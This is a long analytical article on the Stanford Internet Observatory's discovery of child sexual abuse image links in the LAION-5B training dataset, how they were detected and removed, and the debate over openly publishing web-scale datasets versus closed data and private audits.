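# The Stanford finding of child abuse images in LAION-5B and the case against open release

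## What did the Stanford report find in LAION-5B, and how?

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released it in 2022 so that anyone could train AI models on pictures and text together. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studies harm from technology, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse of a child, which are illegal to possess in most countries. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, wrote the report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), to measure how far such images had contributed to training Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B.

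### The dataset and the model

LAION-5B is a table of metadata about images on the web and doesn't contain the images themselves. Each row lists an image's web address, the text that accompanied it, its height and width, and a few software-assigned scores, including one for how well the text fits the image and one for how likely the image is to be pornographic or sexualised. To train a model on it, people run a program that visits the addresses and downloads whatever is still there. LAION's *Appendix (LAION-5B)* puts the download time for the whole set at about a week with ten machines.

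The raw material for LAION-5B came from Common Crawl, a public archive that has published regular snapshots of the web since 2008. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION's unpaid contributors picked out images with alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. They then ran each image and its text through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, and threw out the poor matches. This cut some 50 billion images to just under 6 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English captions. People could inspect only small samples.

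LAION wanted to give outsiders access to training data. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs and Google had trained BASIC on 6.6 billion, but neither company published its data. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that research was therefore becoming concentrated in a few industrial laboratories, and that outsiders could not look in the training data for the causes of a model's bad behaviour. They responded with an open dataset, meaning training data that outsiders can download and inspect. Christoph Schuhmann, the teacher who started the project, also had a more political reason. He told the Associated Press that he wanted to keep a handful of powerful companies from controlling AI (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*).

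The start-up Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, paid for the work. Stability AI also developed Stable Diffusion. Its first training stage used the English part of LAION-5B, and later stages used narrower selections of high-resolution and good-looking images. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version at the centre of the later dispute, started from an earlier version and was trained further on one of the "aesthetic" selections, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its learned parameters, run them and alter them outside the developer's control. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, stays on its developer's servers, where the company can filter both requests and outputs.

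Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only, and wrote in their paper's appendix that it was "neither safe nor responsible" to put models into production on the uncurated data. But this warning was not binding, because LAION released the metadata under a Creative Commons licence that permits any reuse, including commercial reuse, as long as the user gives credit.

### The search

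Thiel's method depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so changing a single pixel breaks the match. A perceptual hash captures how an image looks and still matches after someone has resized or re-encoded it; Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the standard example. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, which allow a computer to recognise those images without anyone viewing them. This is close to a legal necessity for an American university, since US law bars most researchers from viewing CSAM even to verify it.

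The work began in September 2023 with a tip. The AI researcher Alex Champandard had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that PhotoDNA found no match in the sample the outside party brought. But the tip raised the question of how to search the dataset properly.

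The team could not check every entry in LAION-5B. Thiel recalled that the PhotoDNA service accepts about five queries a second by default, and at that rate checking all 5.85 billion entries would take about 37 years. The team therefore started with the entries most likely to be illegal, which it chose mainly by LAION's own score for unsafe content. It sent each entry's web address to Microsoft's service, which fetched the image and compared it with the known hashes. Stanford's machines downloaded no images at this stage.

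The addresses that matched went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which is legally allowed to examine CSAM. Its staff looked at the images, discarded false matches and set apart those in which they could not judge the person's age. Removing false matches made the count more accurate. It also kept the next step, which used the confirmed images as starting points, from searching for unrelated images.

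The next step was to search for similar entries. Software can represent an image as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for images of similar subjects, and the team looked for the other entries closest to each confirmed one. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one run, in a segment of the dataset's multilingual part. Twenty-seven PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 further candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them. Those 88 matches represented 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

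So far the method could find only images that someone had already catalogued. To look for new ones, the team ran images that PhotoDNA had not flagged through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, in a temporary cloud environment. The classifier estimates the probability that an image is CSAM, and the team again sent C3P the addresses of the highest-scoring images. Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, gave the team access to its cryptographic hashes, which are exact fingerprints of image files. The dataset's metadata already contained hashes of its images, so the team could compare the two sets without live links, although this comparison misses any altered copy.

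### The numbers

The report counted 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported. These are separate claims and much of the press coverage ran them together. The other 2,218 remained suspected. How much doubt that leaves depends on how each one came to light: a PhotoDNA match is strong evidence by itself, since Thiel describes false matches as unlikely, while a high score from a classifier is weaker. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* speaks more modestly of "hundreds" of known images. The word "known" probably accounts for the gap, because the report's abstract counts many hundreds of already catalogued instances and adds the new candidates separately. (404 Media's article also mentions "at least 2,000" suspected entries that third parties confirmed, a figure that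 fits neither total.)

The 3,226 entries are about one in 1.8 million of the whole dataset, but that ratio is a poor guide to how common the material was. The team looked only at a subset, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) noted, and picked it because it was suspicious, so it may have missed entries elsewhere. Repeated copies could instead make the ratio too high, since there may be far fewer distinct images than entries.

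About 30% of the links that the team checked were already dead, and the figure was just under 30% in the run of 2,773 candidates. Dead links are one of four reasons the report calls its total "inherently a significant undercount", and IT World Canada also lists the other three. Hash lists are incomplete, so they miss images that nobody has reported. The team could not access the images as LAION originally downloaded them. The classifiers that decided which entries looked unsafe make mistakes, so some illegal images will have been among the entries that nobody checked.

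Only the effect of the dead links is easy to estimate. If they had led to CSAM as often as the live ones did, the true number would be about 43% higher than the count. Thiel told Hendrix that 30 to 50% was a reasonable range for this effect, and expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other content. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the full amount was two to five times what the team had found. That would be roughly 6,500 to 16,000 entries based on the suspected total, or 2,000 to 5,000 based on the validated one, but no measurement narrows this guess.

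Newspapers most often quoted the report's claim that anyone with a copy of LAION-5B "populated even in late 2023" possesses thousands of illegal images. A "populated" copy includes the downloaded pictures as well as the list of links. The validated count alone does not quite reach "thousands", so the claim relies on the suspected entries or on the undercount, and both seem reasonable to me. LAION took its datasets offline as the report came out. It later removed 2,236 links to make a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

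### Why LAION's filters missed it

LAION had tried to keep illegal images out. Its contributors used CLIP to compare each image with a list of unwanted concepts and dropped images that matched too closely. Thiel objected that some of the concepts made little sense. A few were legal categories, which a model that has learned what things look like can't recognize, and people who post abuse images don't label them in legal terms.

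LAION chose to label sexual content in general and leave it in the dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study such material and users to decide what to exclude. Their first classifier for labelling it recognised about 96% of the unsafe images in their test, but none of its five categories, which ran from neutral to pornographic, concerned age. An abuse image could therefore correctly get a high unsafe score and stay in the dataset with its label. This also made the label a good starting point for Thiel.

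Comparing images with lists of known hashes would have caught material that the classifier could not, but LAION did not do this. The appendix explains that the team avoided commercial tools for tagging sexual content so that every part of the project would be open source. Secret hash lists are also hard to reconcile with that principle. In *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023), Thiel put more weight on inexperience, saying that the builders seemed to be AI enthusiasts without much background in safety measures. Thiel thought they could have removed every known image during the crawl if they had consulted a child-safety organisation. This is plausible for images already on the lists at the time, though LAION would have needed much faster access than Stanford's five queries a second.

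The images in Common Crawl came from ordinary sites, including mainstream social media and popular adult sites. Large platforms usually check an image against the hash lists when a user uploads it. Thiel assumed that much of the material was uploaded before those checks began or before its hashes were added to the lists. Few platforms seem to go back and scan the images they already store.

### Warnings before December 2023

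Researchers had already warned about LAION's data. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe audited LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that Birhane and colleagues found significant rates of hateful content, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs in that audit and a later one of LAION-5B's English part. Google's developers, who had used LAION-400M for the first version of their image generator Imagen, came to a similar view and did not release the model. LAION responded to the 2021 audit by improving its labels and repeating that the data were for research. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the LAION-5B paper, saw no serious ethical issues.

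The audits dealt with pornography and prejudice but did not establish how much CSAM the data contained, and there were only scattered remarks on that subject. 404 Media found a 2021 chat message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that the team had tried to remove links to CSAM "but there's no guarantee all of them are out." In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, and a LAION engineer answered seven months later that the link was dead and the entry was now gone. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been pointing to some of the images in online forums since April 2023. But Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote after Champandard's public complaints that people had spent a great deal of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

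The law helps explain how this could go on. A volunteer who suspected an entry could not lawfully open it to check, and one who stumbled on an abuse image had reason to keep quiet. Thiel added a way of counting that avoided this problem.

### What the report claims about cause

Image generators were already known to be capable of producing CSAM. Six months earlier, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) had described abusers using open-source models to make it. The usual explanation was concept combination, a model's ability to depict together two things that appeared only separately in its training data. A model trained on adult pornography and harmless photographs of children can therefore produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

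The December report identifies CSAM in the training data as a second contributor. It says the presence of these images does not necessarily "drastically" influence a model's output beyond what concept combination makes possible, but that the material "likely does still exert influence". Thiel is more worried about repeated images, because a model trained many times on the same picture is more likely to produce something resembling it, and therefore resembling a real victim.

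I think this is a reasonable inference about models from a measurement of data. Hash matching, similarity search and classifiers all examine the dataset, and none of these methods compares a model trained on the images with one that wasn't. The totals also cover all of LAION-5B, though a model may train on only part of it. For example, the run that began with 27 matches took place in the multilingual part, whereas Stable Diffusion's first training stage used the English part. Stability AI also pointed out in response to the report that its models had trained on a filtered subset. Some press accounts went further than the evidence. O'Brien and Hadero wrote that the images "have made it easier" for AI systems to produce explicit pictures of children, a stronger claim than any in the report's passage on cause.

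Thiel told Hendrix that the early models became capable of producing CSAM largely by combining concepts, since they had trained on sexual images of adults and on images of children as well as on the abuse material. Later work suggests that this is hard to prevent. Cretu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that even filtering images of children out of the training data gives only limited protection.

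The report's recommendations cover much more than the links that the team found. It says that future dataset builders should check images against lists of known CSAM or work with organisations such as NCMEC and C3P, and that anyone holding a training set derived from LAION-5B should delete it or have an intermediary clean it. Ideally, web-scale datasets would stay in research settings, and models for the public would be trained on better-curated data. The report also questions whether photographs of children, however innocent, belong in training data without their families' consent. It recommends that Hugging Face provide better ways to report and remove links, and that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lack safeguards.

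## What did LAION withdraw, and what does Re-LAION-5B fix?

LAION took LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. It told the Associated Press that the removal was temporary (Fortune, 2023). On 30 August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion entries.

### The takedown and the complaint about notice

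In a statement on the day of the takedown, LAION (2023) declared "zero tolerance" for illegal content and pointed to the filters it had used before release. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that is legally allowed to examine CSAM and keeps lists of hashes of it. LAION also invited the Stanford researchers to help improve its filters. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required any CSAM to be deleted immediately.

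LAION urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links themselves. Few could have removed the links, because they had no list of them.

When LAION (2024) announced the cleaned dataset, it complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg, not Stanford, and only a day before publication. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maker and allows time for a fix before publishing. LAION argued that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months, and that the links stayed available during that time.

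Thiel had already confirmed to 404 Media that he had not communicated with LAION before the release. He said the study was not meant as "some kind of gotcha for any of the parties involved", but this was about motive and doesn't answer the point about timing.

LAION's complaint is partly fair, since an earlier warning would have let it withdraw its own copies sooner. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because a software company can send its users a fix, whereas LAION could not recall a list that people had already downloaded. Removing the images from the web also protects against old copies of the list, and Stanford had reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P for that purpose. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, however, this removal was still in progress when the report made the problem public. It is also unclear how fast LAION would have acted on a private warning.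 The user who reported a suspicious entry in 2022 waited seven months for an answer, though LAION would presumably have taken a warning from Stanford more seriously.

### Why LAION could not just delete the links

Thiel told Hendrix that he first planned to delete the bad rows and put the rest back online, but he gave up that plan. Datasets like this one are kept in repositories that log every change, so the log would show exactly which few thousand addresses had been removed. Hiding the log would not have helped, because anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and find the missing rows, which would amount to a directory of CSAM. Thiel was also unsure whether publishing such a list would be legal.

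He concluded that the datasets needed a much bigger change, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children. He told 404 Media that the datasets "kind of just need to be scratched".

LAION removed the suspect links together with tens of millions of other entries, so that comparing the old and new datasets would not single out the suspect links. It chose the other entries by combining its own score for unsafe content with keywords that child-protection organisations had recommended. Even the smaller of its two cuts removed about 65 million entries, or some 29,000 for each suspect link. This only makes the suspect links harder to find, so protection also depends on removing the images at their source.

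The wide cut probably also removed some illegal images that are on nobody's list, because it covered the kind of entry where most of the known matches were. Re-LAION-5B may therefore be cleaner than the count of matched links suggests.

### The matching

LAION needed to find the suspect entries without opening them, and an unrelated precaution made this possible. In early 2023 it had computed cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images, following a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues of how an attacker might poison a dataset with false images. LAION could now compare those stored hashes with lists from outside organisations and never visit a link. Between February and April 2024 it worked through these lists:

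| Source of the list | Date in 2024 | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF, first list | 22 February | 1.5 million | 11 |
| C3P | 20 March | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF, enlarged list | 26 March | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
| Thiel | 24 April | 3,114 | 1,714 |

IWF and C3P together supplied 16.2 million hashes. The matches from C3P, IWF and Stanford add up to 2,861, but the lists overlap, and LAION gives the total as 2,236 links. LAION says these links include the 1,008 that outside bodies had validated for Stanford.

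The number of matches depended heavily on whose list LAION used. C3P's list was about six times as long as IWF's enlarged list and produced more than sixty times as many matches. LAION had already partnered with IWF before the report, and would have found 18 links using IWF's lists alone.

LAION concluded that current filters cannot reliably keep CSAM out of a dataset of this size, and recommended that anyone who builds one from the web obtain hash lists from organisations like IWF and C3P. Thiel had said LAION should have done something close to this from the start.

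The cleaning also covered some ordinary photographs of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children after reviewing less than 0.0001% of the dataset. LAION removed matches to the 399 links the group sent, although it judged that many of the links held no private information.

### The two versions

LAION released the cleaned data in two forms. Re-LAION-5B-research leaves out the matched links and the 65 million other entries, about 1.1% of the original. Re-LAION-5B-research-safe also leaves out most of the remaining sexual content, which brings the cut to about 176 million entries, or 3%. (The published total of 5,526,641,167 entries is some 320 million below the original 5.85 billion. Neither cut is large enough to explain that, and LAION doesn't account for the difference.)

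Both versions are on Hugging Face behind a form. Users must state their affiliation and accept that the data are for research and may contain disturbing material. LAION strongly advises against using the datasets in industry, and even more strongly against using them unmodified to build products. But it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so the form's conditions are almost the only restriction on such use.

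The Re-LAION-5B data do not appear to have changed since July 2024. LAION last updated the research version's files on 5 June 2024 and the research-safe version's files in the first days of July. The collection page for the research-safe version is dated 20 October 2025, but the files listed there are still from 2024. The newest releases on LAION's *News & releases* page in August 2026 were audio and video collections.

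Hash lists keep growing. LAION describes its check as current to July 2024, although the last list in its own chronology arrived in April. The check did not cover any image that IWF or C3P catalogued later. People still use the dataset, and the English part of the safer version had 1,781 downloads in one month in spring 2026, according to LAION's page.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM in the original dataset. It says this figure "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands and supports a total of one to two thousand.

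In places LAION limits the claim to material that IWF and C3P knew about in July 2024. Jenia Jitsev, its scientific lead, kept to that wording on the day of the release, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The limited claim is mostly sound, but LAION goes too far when it uses it to refute estimates of all the abuse material in the dataset, including images that neither organisation had listed.

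LAION's own figures count against the broader claim. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches and IWF's 18, so together they account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Stanford's list. The 16.2 million hashes from two specialist organisations therefore missed more than a thousand links that a small university team had flagged after searching part of the dataset. The part that Stanford did not search probably contains more such links.

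Some of the gap is probably because LAION matched only cryptographic hashes, which would have missed the resized or re-saved copies that Stanford could catch with PhotoDNA.

A further 1,400 of the hashes on Stanford's list matched nothing in LAION-5B, and LAION doesn't say why. If they belong to images that Stanford reached through the dataset's links, the files may have changed after LAION computed its hashes, and LAION's count of 2,236 would then omit those entries. Stanford counted 3,226 suspected entries, well above the supposed maximum of 2,236, but LAION compares its result only with the 1,008 validated entries.

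The figure of 2,236 may also be too high. Stanford's list may have included images that only looked suspicious, and LAION could not lawfully open them to check. LAION mainly points to dead links. It reasons that Stanford used the same information from C3P and validated 1,008 live links in December 2023, so the other 1,228 matches were very likely dead by then.

That would make 55% of the matched links dead, compared with about 30% of all the links that Stanford checked. The higher rate is believable, since child-protection organisations work to get known abuse images removed. But LAION's subtraction is correct only if Stanford examined every matching link and validated all the live ones. Stanford searched only part of the dataset, and more than 2,000 of its suspected entries were never validated externally, so some of the 1,228 could well have been live.

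Dead links reduce the amount of illegal material that someone could reach through the list today, but not the amount that went into models. A link that died in 2023 could still have supplied an image to a developer who downloaded the dataset in 2022.

So the figure of 2,236 could be too high or too low, and is better treated as a count of matches than as a limit. It does not refute Thiel's guess about the full amount, because it falls within the range that the guess gives when calculated from the validated entries. But LAION's result makes the highest reading of the guess, about 16,000 entries, look less likely. If the dataset had contained that many, C3P's 14 million hashes would probably have matched more than 1,129, even allowing for altered copies.

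### What the re-release cannot reach

Re-LAION-5B replaces the list that LAION distributes, but it has no effect on copies that other people made. One copy was still on Hugging Face when the cleaned version came out, and the company later disabled it. Hugging Face's notice in its place, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B. Copies on private servers can't be disabled this way.

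LAION proposes that people clean their existing copies using the same comparison that made the repair difficult. They can check their data against Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry that is absent from it, without learning which of the millions of deleted entries were suspect. The method also works for smaller or modified collections that others built from LAION-5B. Anyone who has already downloaded the pictures must delete the stored files as well as the rows. LAION's spokesperson Nate Tyler acknowledged to Fortune (2024) that the images stay on the web until their hosts take them down.

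Models are harder to fix than the dataset, because a model keeps what it learned from an image after the link to that image is removed. Human Rights Watch stressed this limit when it welcomed the removal of the children's photographs. Thiel had told Hendrix in December 2023 that most of the harm lay in the models. He later commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, but said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution. Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before Re-LAION-5B came out.

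## Does the finding show that large datasets should not be published?

LAION could replace its own list of links but not the copies that other people had made. Critics of open datasets took this as a reason not to publish web-scale training data at all, or at least not before someone has checked it properly.

### The case against publishing

The argument against publishing large datasets starts from the presence of abuse images on the web. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University told 404 Media that some datasets are bound to contain such images, because the large platforms contain them and police them badly. Thiel took a similar view of unvetted crawls, and told Hendrix that developers can no longer compile datasets from them.

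Publishing such a crawl spreads the images to everyone who downloads the full set. Thiel told 404 Media that this included people who wanted it only for research. The images were already on the public web, but developers made new copies of them, usually without knowing it.

No one can recall those copies either. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that cleaning an open dataset or stopping its distribution is hard when no central authority hosts the data.

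Thiel's conclusions from this varied in strength. In his report, he recommended that such datasets ideally stay in research settings. He told O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press that a scrape of the whole internet should have been "confined to a research operation, if anything", and that nobody should have open-sourced it "without a lot more rigorous attention". He gave 404 Media stricter advice, saying that sites should stop hosting the LAION datasets for download, though there might be a case for keeping research copies. Neither press statement amounts to a rule against publishing large datasets in general, because the first would allow publication after much better checks and the second concerned only LAION's datasets.

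Much of the argument applies equally to private datasets. A company that crawls the web and keeps the result to itself also stores the images and may train on them. Bryce Westlake, a forensic science professor, told 404 Media that society will accept only a dataset with no abuse images in it, and that this is impossible. If the standard is zero, nobody should collect data on this scale, whether or not they publish it. The objection specific to publishing is that it creates more copies, which can't be recalled.

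### Six years of NudeNet

That objection became stronger in October 2025, when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity. According to *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, C3P found nearly 680 images, through image matching and manual review, that it knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful material of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims.

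This is about one image in a thousand, a far higher rate than Thiel's count gives for LAION-5B. The two rates are not really comparable, because NudeNet's makers were collecting nudity and C3P's category is broader than CSAM. But NudeNet shows that LAION-5B was not an isolated case. NudeNet also contained the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloaded it received abuse images.

The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. C3P looked more closely at 50 of these and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. After C3P sent a removal notice, the identified images disappeared from the site, but the notice could not remove researchers' own copies.

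NudeNet also shows a weakness in the proposal to keep such datasets in research settings. Its users were largely researchers, and most researchers have no more right to possess these images than anyone else. Restricting access would reduce the number of copies, but someone would still have to check the data first. C3P likewise wants distributors and users to check datasets with organisations that can verify images, and ethics boards to ask where a project's data came from. It did not call for an end to publishing datasets.

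### The reply from transparency

Defenders of open data answer that Stanford could make its count only because LAION had published the dataset. LAION calls an open approach "the most effective and safe one", because anyone can inspect a dataset and help correct it. It also points out that the makers of many open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, do not disclose their training data, so others cannot reproduce their results. Knowing Machines, a research project that investigated LAION-5B, holds that examining training sets is perhaps the only way to get a clear look at the models. Its researchers criticised how LAION had assembled the dataset but gave it credit for releasing the data openly, according to Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm*.

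Abeba Birhane, who had criticised LAION in her audits for years, went further and said that the closed datasets of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google were "much worse than the open LAION dataset", according to Vice's *Child Sex Abuse Material Was Found In a Major AI Dataset* (2023). Her reason was that independent auditors rarely examine them. This is a good reason to distrust closed datasets, but it doesn't show that they are worse, because nobody outside the companies has measured them.

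Thiel accepted much of the reply. He told Hendrix that he had expected people to treat his report as evidence against open-source models, and agreed that the analysis was possible only because the developers had been open about their training material. Some of his colleagues think open-source models should not exist, but he disagrees. He suspected that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted enough transparency for others to audit their training data in a similar way.

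Thiel's support for transparency is compatible with his wanting the LAION datasets taken off download sites, because an auditor can have access to a dataset that the public can't download.

### How much did openness contribute?

LAION-5B had been public for more than a year, and NudeNet for six years, before anyone counted the CSAM in them. These delays weaken the argument for publishing datasets so that anyone can inspect them.

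The law was the main obstacle to outsiders checking LAION-5B for CSAM, because they could not lawfully open a suspect entry. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the general public also has no access to the hash lists, although AI developers do. Stanford could do its audit because it already used PhotoDNA in its work on social media and had C3P to verify the matches. LAION's claim that anyone can check an open dataset is therefore wrong for CSAM, although it holds for many other problems.

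*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* shows what outsiders can find in a public dataset when they can legally inspect it. In it, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that its makers intended as a follow-up to LAION-5B. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the set included at least 136,000 images of résumés and that the face-blurring software had missed at least 100 million faces.

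But CommonPool also illustrates the case against publishing. People had downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Its makers meant it for academic research but chose a licence that permits commercial use, as LAION had done. They also say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. They discarded images that a filter had marked as sexual, which may have removed many of the entries that worried Thiel. Hong and colleagues were auditing for personal information and did not settle whether it had. Thiel's team had scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets may contain abuse images too, as Fortune pointed out.

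Openness helped the Stanford audit in ways that hash lists could not. People without any special authority had browsed the entries and raised the first suspicions, and Stanford did not need LAION's permission to investigate. The owner of a closed dataset could have refused access or picked a friendlier auditor.

### What closed datasets reveal

In January 2026 Bloomberg published the best evidence so far about CSAM in closed training data. Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items to NCMEC during 2025, all from data it had gathered to improve its AI models, according to Bloomberg's story, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon found the items by comparing the data with hashes of known abuse images. NCMEC received more than one million AI-related reports that year, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most of them came from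 Amazon.

These numbers are far larger than the 2,236 links that LAION removed, but they don't prove Birhane right. Amazon says it deliberately set its matching threshold so low that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. It has not said how much data it scanned, so nobody can work out what share of the data matched. It also removed the matches before training, whereas LAION had released its dataset without checking it against hash lists.

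The other large companies together made only "a handful of reports". Google and OpenAI said they had found potential CSAM in their scans and reported it. Anthropic said it searches its training data but has not reported any CSAM from it, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. Outsiders can't tell whether the low numbers reflect cleaner data or weaker searches.

Amazon's reports were also of little use. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where the images came from, so her staff could not get the images taken down. Amazon replied in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024 and that third parties had supplied the data. Stanford had a web address for every entry in LAION-5B and could pass on the ones that matched. This advantage of LAION's format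 comes from recording sources, which a company can do without publishing anything. NCMEC said the few reports from other companies did include usable details.

Secrecy also led the public to misread the numbers for months. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and presented them as a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies also tick when they find old images in training data. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the total did not. The mistake went uncorrected until Bloomberg's reporters questioned Amazon. People also disputed the numbers for LAION-5B, but LAION could at least run its own check and publish the result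 for others to criticise.

### Audits without publication

Searching for known CSAM doesn't require a public dataset. An owner can compare the dataset's stored hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, as LAION did when its dataset was offline, or let an outside auditor do so. For this one purpose, compulsory audits of closed datasets could provide nearly all the benefit of publication without spreading the images. Kale and colleagues want vetted institutions to have secure, limited ways to test whether models can produce CSAM, and a similar arrangement could cover training data.

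LAION has suggested a different remedy: organisations would mix hash lists with large numbers of irrelevant hashes and share them with researchers who build datasets. This would let more people run the check. But a widely available list might help offenders evade detection, and it is not obvious that the extra hashes would prevent that.

Audits would have other disadvantages compared with publication. An auditor assigned to look for CSAM would not have found the résumés in CommonPool. Researchers also couldn't rerun experiments on data they are not allowed to hold, and LAION publishes its datasets mainly so that experiments can be rerun.

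The larger problem is that developers mostly don't offer such access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of leading AI developers, lists training data among the subjects companies are most opaque about. A good system of private audits might well be better than publication, but for now the alternative to an open dataset is usually one that outsiders can't examine at all.

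The Stanford finding may have made this worse. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that developers have become cautious about disclosing their data. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the data for its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data". Taylor and colleagues suggest that this "may be due to" scrutiny of LAION and AI developers.

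Developers have a clear incentive to keep their training data secret, since LAION published its data and was blamed for what was in it. But copyright lawsuits also give them a reason for secrecy, and it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of the CSAM finding. Some of the secrecy predates Thiel's report. Nine days after it came out, he told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion already disclosed less about their training.

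There are also signs of a better response. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that over the previous year many more developers had asked for help cleaning their datasets, including some of the biggest. He did not say whether LAION's experience had prompted them.

### What lawmakers took from it

A few days after the report, US Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Thiel had not studied the bill when Hendrix asked about it, but he said lawmakers should focus on transparency rather than strict rules about how people distribute or host things.

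The finding more directly influenced the U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced on 22 July 2025. The bill doesn't mention LAION-5B, but the sponsors' announcement, Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), gives Stanford's discovery of more than 3,000 likely CSAM entries as background. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets that developers build with web crawlers. It would not restrict publication, and it treats open and closed datasets alike.

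The bill would protect developers and data collectors who follow the framework from lawsuits over the screening itself, unless they acted recklessly or with gross negligence. This matters because a developer who looks for CSAM risks legal trouble for handling what it finds. But the protection covers people who build datasets or commercial AI systems, so it probably excludes an outside auditor in Stanford's position. The bill would therefore encourage owners to check their own data but do little for independent checks.

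The sponsors also made two mistakes about the evidence in their announcement. They said that the Stanford researchers screened multiple datasets, but the researchers scanned only LAION's. They also cited the nearly half a million AI-related reports from early 2025 as a sign that AI-generated material was spreading, but most of those reports were of matches that Amazon found in training data. Those matches would have supported a bill about screening training data better than the senators' argument did.

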